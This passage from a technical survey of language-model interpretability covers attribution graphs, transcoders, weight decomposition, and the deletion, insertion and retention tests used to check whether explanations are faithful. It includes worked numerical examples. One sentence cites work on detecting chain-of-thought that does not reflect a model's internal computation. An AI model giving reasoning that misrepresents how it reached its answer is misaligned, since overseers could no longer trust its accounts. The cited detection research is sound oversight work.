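Outside researchers can now compute these graphs for smaller open models with the open-source library Circuit-Tracer and view them on the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) added a library for training cross-layer transcoders, which takes a lot of computation. Training one with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. For a 9-billion-parameter model, Ameisen and colleagues had estimated about 3,800 processor-hours. *CLT-Forge* reports that features carry about 80% of the influence in graphs for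 GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but its graphs still freeze attention.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates the grouping step. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules then classify each feature by where it is active. For example, a feature that is always most active on "Texas" represents that word, while one that is active just before "capital" probably promotes it.

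In a test on the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the rules put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, which carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer. An existing manual grouping had 21 features in five groups and carried 30%. The automatic grouping covers more of the computation but gives a person more features to check.

*ADAG* (2026) also groups nodes automatically and describes the groups, but it uses the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected tokens in a model's written reasoning to help detect reasoning that doesn't reflect the model's internal computation.

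### Planning across model sizes

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoder graphs to compare five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The right choice depends on "accountant", a word the model hasn't written yet. All the models did well when the answer was "a", but only the largest was right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "an".

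In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When the models had failed, multiplying the features' activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features didn't help in this way. The smaller models therefore had parts of the same mechanism but didn't use them reliably.

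Results for longer plans were weaker. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku activated "rabbit" features before writing a line that ended in "rabbit", and they saw similar signs of planning in about half the poems they studied. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features in the larger Qwen models, the final word often changed to match. But the words before it didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach, so the models showed little sign of building the line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen note that few open transcoders exist for large models, which limits studies of this kind.

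### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders imitate a layer's outputs, so their features may not correspond to anything in its weights. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version that worked on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the idea to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

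W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each term reads one direction in the hidden state (V) and writes one direction (U). A second network estimates which terms are necessary at each token. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other terms is weakened or removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

This test is stricter than removing all the supposedly unnecessary terms together. Suppose one term adds 3 to the logit of "German" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both might seem unnecessary. Removing either alone changes it by 3, so both are necessary under the stricter test.

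The model used about 205 of roughly 10,000 active terms per token. With only the necessary terms, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the original model's loss after 12% of its training. The decomposition tolerated only moderately damaging combinations. It clearly outperformed transcoders at the same sparsity when each method used its usual training objective, but not when both used the same objective.

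Unlike transcoders, the method also applies to attention layers, where it found terms that span several heads. However, a four-layer model is a weak test of factual recall. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) compares another weight-based method with transcoders in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but at that size the transcoders replace only one MLP matrix in a single layer.

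### Whether the features are the model's own units

If a transcoder finds units that the model uses, retraining it should find most of them again. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and these accounted for 14% of feature activations. The rest may describe the layer's outputs well without being units the model uses.

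Many of the features that did recur had encoder and decoder vectors that both closely matched a single MLP neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these neuron features. Across 13 open transcoders, they were a minority of all features but often accounted for about half or more of the activations in late layers.

Neuron features also accounted for nearly all the transcoder's agreement with the layer's response to small changes in its input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but 0.05 for the remaining features. This supports Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons can give explanations as sparse as those based on learned features.

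Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski later got a different result by keeping only the most active neurons and training one linear map to correct their combined output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

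The evidence against transcoders is incomplete. In the million-feature test, about half of the recurring features were not neuron features, so neurons don't account for all the stable features. Transcoders also found features for specific two-word phrases that single neurons almost never isolated. Neuron features were rare in early layers, where much of the recall about a named person seems to happen. The main experiments used separate transcoders for each layer. There were only preliminary tests of the cross-layer type used for Anthropic's graphs.

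Interventions provide the main opposing evidence. Birardi and Paulo used their automatic groups to repeat the Texas–California swap on a large scale in Gemma-2-2B. They suppressed features for one item, amplified those for another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention change in response.

| Question | Swaps tested | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
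| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% |

Random sets with the same number of features in each layer succeeded in only 0.7% of the state swaps, so the labels clearly pick out features that affect the answer. However, the success rates are somewhat inflated because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of feature groups for each pair and searched for an effective strength. Some combinations also included features that directly promote the new answer, which can produce that answer without an intermediate step through the state.

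A successful swap is stronger evidence for a group of features than for the individual features in it. Suppose the model uses two directions, (1, 0) for "Texas" and (0, 1) for "law", but a transcoder learns (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) instead. Adding the two learned features gives (1.4, 0), which changes only "Texas". An intervention on the pair would work perfectly, even though neither feature matches a direction the model uses.

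Shabalin and Piotrowski examined transcoder features that contribute to addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier work had traced the computation to 28 neurons. Removing the contributions of the features that matched those neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had strong effects. The state swaps acted on whole groups, so they don't show whether the features that matter for factual recall also match neurons.

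## How explanations are tested for faithfulness

Researchers usually test word scores with a deletion test, in which they remove words in order of score, highest first, and track the probability of the model's original answer. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with all the words removed and restores them in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly if the scores are faithful.

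### Deletion and insertion on four words

Suppose a model completes "Merkel's mother tongue is" with "German", and an attribution method ranks the words in the order "Merkel's", "tongue", "mother", "is". The table gives invented probabilities of "German" as each test works through the ranking.

| Words removed or restored so far | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Merkel's | 0.10 | 0.40 |
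| Merkel's, tongue | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Merkel's, tongue, mother | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The area under each curve turns it into a single number. With four equal steps, the areas are

deletion = ¼ · (0.80/2 + 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02/2) ≈ 0.15

insertion = ¼ · (0.02/2 + 0.40 + 0.62 + 0.74 + 0.80/2) ≈ 0.54

A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Reversing the ranking, so that it starts with "is", would swap the two areas, because removing words in one order produces the same partial prompts as restoring them in the reverse order.

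Removing tokens one at a time takes one run per token, so researchers remove them in groups when prompts are long. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, divides the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups, so each curve takes at most 21 runs.

An explanation can do well on a masking test and still be incomplete. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking the words Integrated Gradients ranked highest in posts labelled for hate speech greatly reduced the model's accuracy. But those words were mostly a narrow set of toxic keywords, and the method overlooked other words that mattered in context.

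### What replaces a removed word

Studies differ in what they mean by removing a word. *Tracing the Evidence* replaces the word with a padding token, and *DMDIntel* replaces it with whitespace. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the token in the prompt, so the other tokens keep their positions, but stops every position from attending to it.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this choice matters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, then either deleted the rest or filled the gaps with words from other texts. If s is the model's score for its original answer, the share of the prediction that survives is

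retention = [s(kept words) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

In one example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72 and a retention of 0.79. Replacing them with filler words instead produces "gorgeous a seductive an", with a score of 0.61 and a retention of 0.39.

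Basu and Chakraborty also compared the selected words with 50 random selections of the same size, because removing almost any words can damage an output. In the film example, the selected words beat 92% of the random selections when the other words were removed, but only 68% when they were replaced with filler.

The comparison was repeated with seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Results with deletion and filler differed most for Llama 3.2 on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Attention beat random selections 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with filler, while gradient scores beat them about 83% or 84% of the time in both tests. Attention therefore looks slightly better than gradients with deletion and far worse with filler. On long film reviews, filler usually gave the higher figures, probably because deleting most of a review leaves very unnatural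 text.

Replacing tokens with padding seems especially risky when testing models that generate text. In a small test with GPT-2, attention's win rate was 59.8% when tokens were deleted but 13.4% when they were replaced with padding. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to degenerate outputs.

In 18 of the 56 English deletion tests, the words the method chose did worse than random ones. Most of these cases involved gradient scores, often because they favoured function words at the start of a sentence. But most of the 18 win rates were between 40% and 50%, so these explanations were closer to useless than to systematically wrong. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two kinds of replacement and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

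### How much text a method keeps

A softer kind of test uses the scores themselves as probabilities. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in the prompt 90% of the time, and a zero vector replaces it otherwise. The test then measures how far the model's output probabilities move:

sufficiency = 1 − (change with the kept words) / (change with every word zeroed)

Negative results count as zero. A companion test removes high-scoring words instead and looks for a large change.

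Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these tests. A method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, so the output changes less even if the scores are meaningless. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept an average of 80 words and had a sufficiency of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and had a sufficiency of 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores, and it kept 62 words.

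Their correction, published in January 2026, raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words, π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₙ^α) / n = π

Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 1.6 words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which keep one word on average. Another method's scores are 0.36, 0.04, 0.04 and 0, which keep only 0.44 words on average. Taking square roots gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which also keep one word on average. Both methods now keep the same amount of text, and each method's ranking of the words is unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

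After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, as they should. But for each model, they still beat at least two of the eight real methods in the companion removal test. Most methods outperformed random scores only when the test kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of surrounding text or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

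Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average score in the removal test for both models. For one of them, plain attention would have a higher average than Grad-ELLM if a single dataset of yes-or-no questions were excluded. Scores on that dataset are several times larger than on the others.

Some newer comparisons don't use the correction. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report that their method is more faithful than its competitors on the original soft tests. Part of its lead could therefore come from keeping a different amount of text.

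### Attention, gradients and decomposition on the same model

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues compared several families of methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They used three tasks: completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage, and judging film reviews. They replaced removed tokens with zero vectors and measured the area under the deletion curve ("disruption") and the insertion curve ("recovery"). The table shows recovery minus disruption, so higher is better.

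| Method | Factual recall | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
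| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Information Flow Routes traces how attention mixes tokens, and DePass splits the hidden states into separate contributions and carries them forward through the network. LTP, Jantsch and colleagues' method, works backwards from the vector that the model compares with the final hidden state to calculate the answer's logit. It passes this vector back through a linear approximation of each layer, including the parts that determine where attention goes. A token's score is the product of its initial vector and the vector that arrives at its position.

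LTP came first on all three tasks. The best competitor reached 97% of LTP's result on reading comprehension, 70% on factual recall and 39% on film reviews. The answer to a reading question is often in one short span, while many words contribute to a review's verdict. Removing words at random barely affected the results on reviews (disruption 84.44, recovery 85.93), which suggests that the remaining words usually carried enough of the sentiment.

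Average attention unexpectedly beat Integrated Gradients on every task. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that attention weights can pick out informative words even if they don't explain how a model uses them. The set-up also helped attention, because the researchers removed only ordinary tokens from factual prompts, and only tokens in the passage or review for the other tasks, so a large weight on a start token did not lower its score.

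Using zero vectors may also favour LTP, because its scores estimate what a token's vector contributes compared with a vector of zeros, which is close to what the test measures. Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering on five other models, including one with 32 billion parameters, but no results with other replacements. They also leave out AttnLRP, a strong competitor from which LTP borrows its treatment of softmax.

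### Relevance propagation and wrong answers

AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a relevance value at the output and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. If a unit has a relevance of 10, and two inputs contributed 4 and 1 to its activation of 5, those inputs receive relevances of 8 and 2. An input that feeds several units receives the sum of its shares. AttnLRP uses special rules for attention and other non-linear parts, and needs only one backward pass. Its rules don't keep the total relevance exactly constant.

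In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, published in April 2026, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to study why small Qwen3 models fail on benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics, coding and long tasks with tools. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on track. They then attributed the difference between the two logits to the words of the prompt:

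Δ = logit(wrong token) − logit(better token)

One prompt asked for a trip itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. A model with 0.6 billion parameters put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls", where "and" would have followed the instruction. AttnLRP showed that the word "commas" had done little to discourage this error, while in a 4-billion-parameter model the same word counted clearly against the comma. Plain gradients instead highlighted words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

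The researchers tested the scores on 60 randomly chosen failures by masking the highest-ranked tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases in which the error disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, an older variant | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Someone can therefore use these scores to find the part of a prompt worth rewriting. But the test counts a case as fixed if the model chooses any other token, even another wrong one. It also has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how many randomly chosen tokens someone would have to mask to get the same result.

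The word scores did not help explain 23 of 57 failures from three of the benchmarks. Following relevance from layer to layer helped with some of these, but a large share of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about "1.4" and chose "0" as the next digit instead of "1". Scores can highlight the numbers in the problem, but they can't show how the model did the calculation. Deciding whether a score map explains an error also takes judgment. Before Tan and colleagues discussed their criteria, two annotators agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

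The researchers could analyse only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, mainly because it was hard to find a single replacement token that would lead to a correct answer. An error that builds up over several steps has no such token, so this method can't explain it.

### Influence through the model's own sentences

When a model writes several sentences, later ones depend on earlier ones as well as on the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The model can work out the age from its own first sentence, so scores that attribute the second sentence directly to the prompt can miss the source of the birth year.

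*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) adds up the indirect effects. Its method, CAGE, can use scores from any existing attribution method. It scores each generated sentence against the prompt and all earlier generated sentences, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose the sentence about his age gets 0.1 from source A, 0.1 from source B and 0.8 from the sentence about his birth. That sentence gets 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B. The total influence of each source on the age is then

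A: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

B: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

The direct scores alone would make the two sources look equally important. For longer texts, CAGE adds up all the paths at once. If M is the matrix of rescaled scores and I the identity matrix, the total influence is

M + M² + M³ + … = M · (I − M)⁻¹

These graphs connect pieces of text, unlike the graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, which connect features inside the model.

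Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE beat the direct scores in all 80 deletion tests in their main results. The average improvement was 11% on questions about long texts and lists of facts, and 16% on mathematical word problems. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as an area of 0.184 compared with 0.185.

They also added irrelevant sentences to the mathematical problems and measured coverage, the fraction of necessary sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average and did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. For the simplest removal method, coverage rose from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44, so more than half the necessary sentences still got too much or too little credit. The measure also assumes that every necessary sentence matters equally, but the model may not have used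 them that way.

CAGE assumes that influence multiplies along each path. It discards negative scores, so it ignores any sentence that made a later one less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results much worse, and they describe CAGE's graph as an abstraction rather than a picture of the model's internal computation.

### What deletion tests can't detect

Deletion and insertion tests change the prompt and measure the effect on the output. Like interaction coefficients, they can't distinguish models that respond alike but store their knowledge differently. Basu and Chakraborty accept this limit and say they measure "behavioral" rather than "mechanistic" faithfulness.

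The tests can penalise a method for crediting evidence that the model already knows, such as an added sentence about Merkel's mother tongue, because removing that evidence barely lowers the curve. Trinh and colleagues point out that the tests also tend to favour methods that themselves work by removing parts of the input.

Applying the same tests to a model's components brings the measurement closer to the mechanism, but a higher recovery score doesn't always mean a more complete explanation. When Jantsch and colleagues restored only the attention heads and neurons that LTP ranked highest, recovery on factual prompts reached 123.5. Restoring only the helpful components can make the answer more likely than it was in the full model, because the components that normally suppress it are missing. An explanation that omits those components leaves out part of the model's computation.

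*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists several properties to test separately, including whether scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and whether the findings hold with a new random seed or a reworded prompt. The list also includes whether the identified parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. A deletion curve for words tests only some of these properties, and only for the input.

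### Models with known contents and new interventions

Researchers can test claims about stored knowledge by controlling what a model learns. Trinh and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models on a chosen collection of passages. The collection shows what information the models were given during fine-tuning, but not which weights store it.

To test explanations of a model's mechanisms, researchers can build a model whose workings they already know. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows what each part does and can check whether an attribution method finds the right parts. InterpBench provides more realistic transformers with known circuits, the sets of connected parts that carry out a task. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain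 what a circuit does. Good results on these models are encouraging, but a short program is much simpler than a language model that has learned millions of facts from text.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses ordinary language models instead. One part tests whether attribution methods can find a subnetwork responsible for a behaviour. The test replaces all activations outside the subnetwork with those from a contrasting prompt. Arora and colleagues used the benchmark to test RelP, a form of relevance propagation, on Llama 3.1, and found that RelP worked well for scoring the connections between components. But the benchmark treats whole attention heads and MLP layers as units, so it can't test whether a method finds the right neurons within a layer.

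An explanation can also be tested by using it to predict the effects of interventions that were not used to build it. LTP calculates its scores without activation patching, so Jantsch and colleagues could use patching as a separate check. They compared the two methods on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. The correlation was 0.80, and the methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was largely noise. The feature swaps used to validate attribution graphs are similar tests, although holding attention fixed makes some of their results almost automatic.

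Predictions like these could distinguish between the possible explanations of the Merkel prompt. Saynova and colleagues' control with invented names would help to tell a recalled fact from a guess. If the model recalls the fact, disabling the MLP layers that supply it should remove the answer. Disabling them should do less harm when the prompt states Merkel's mother tongue, because the model can then copy it.
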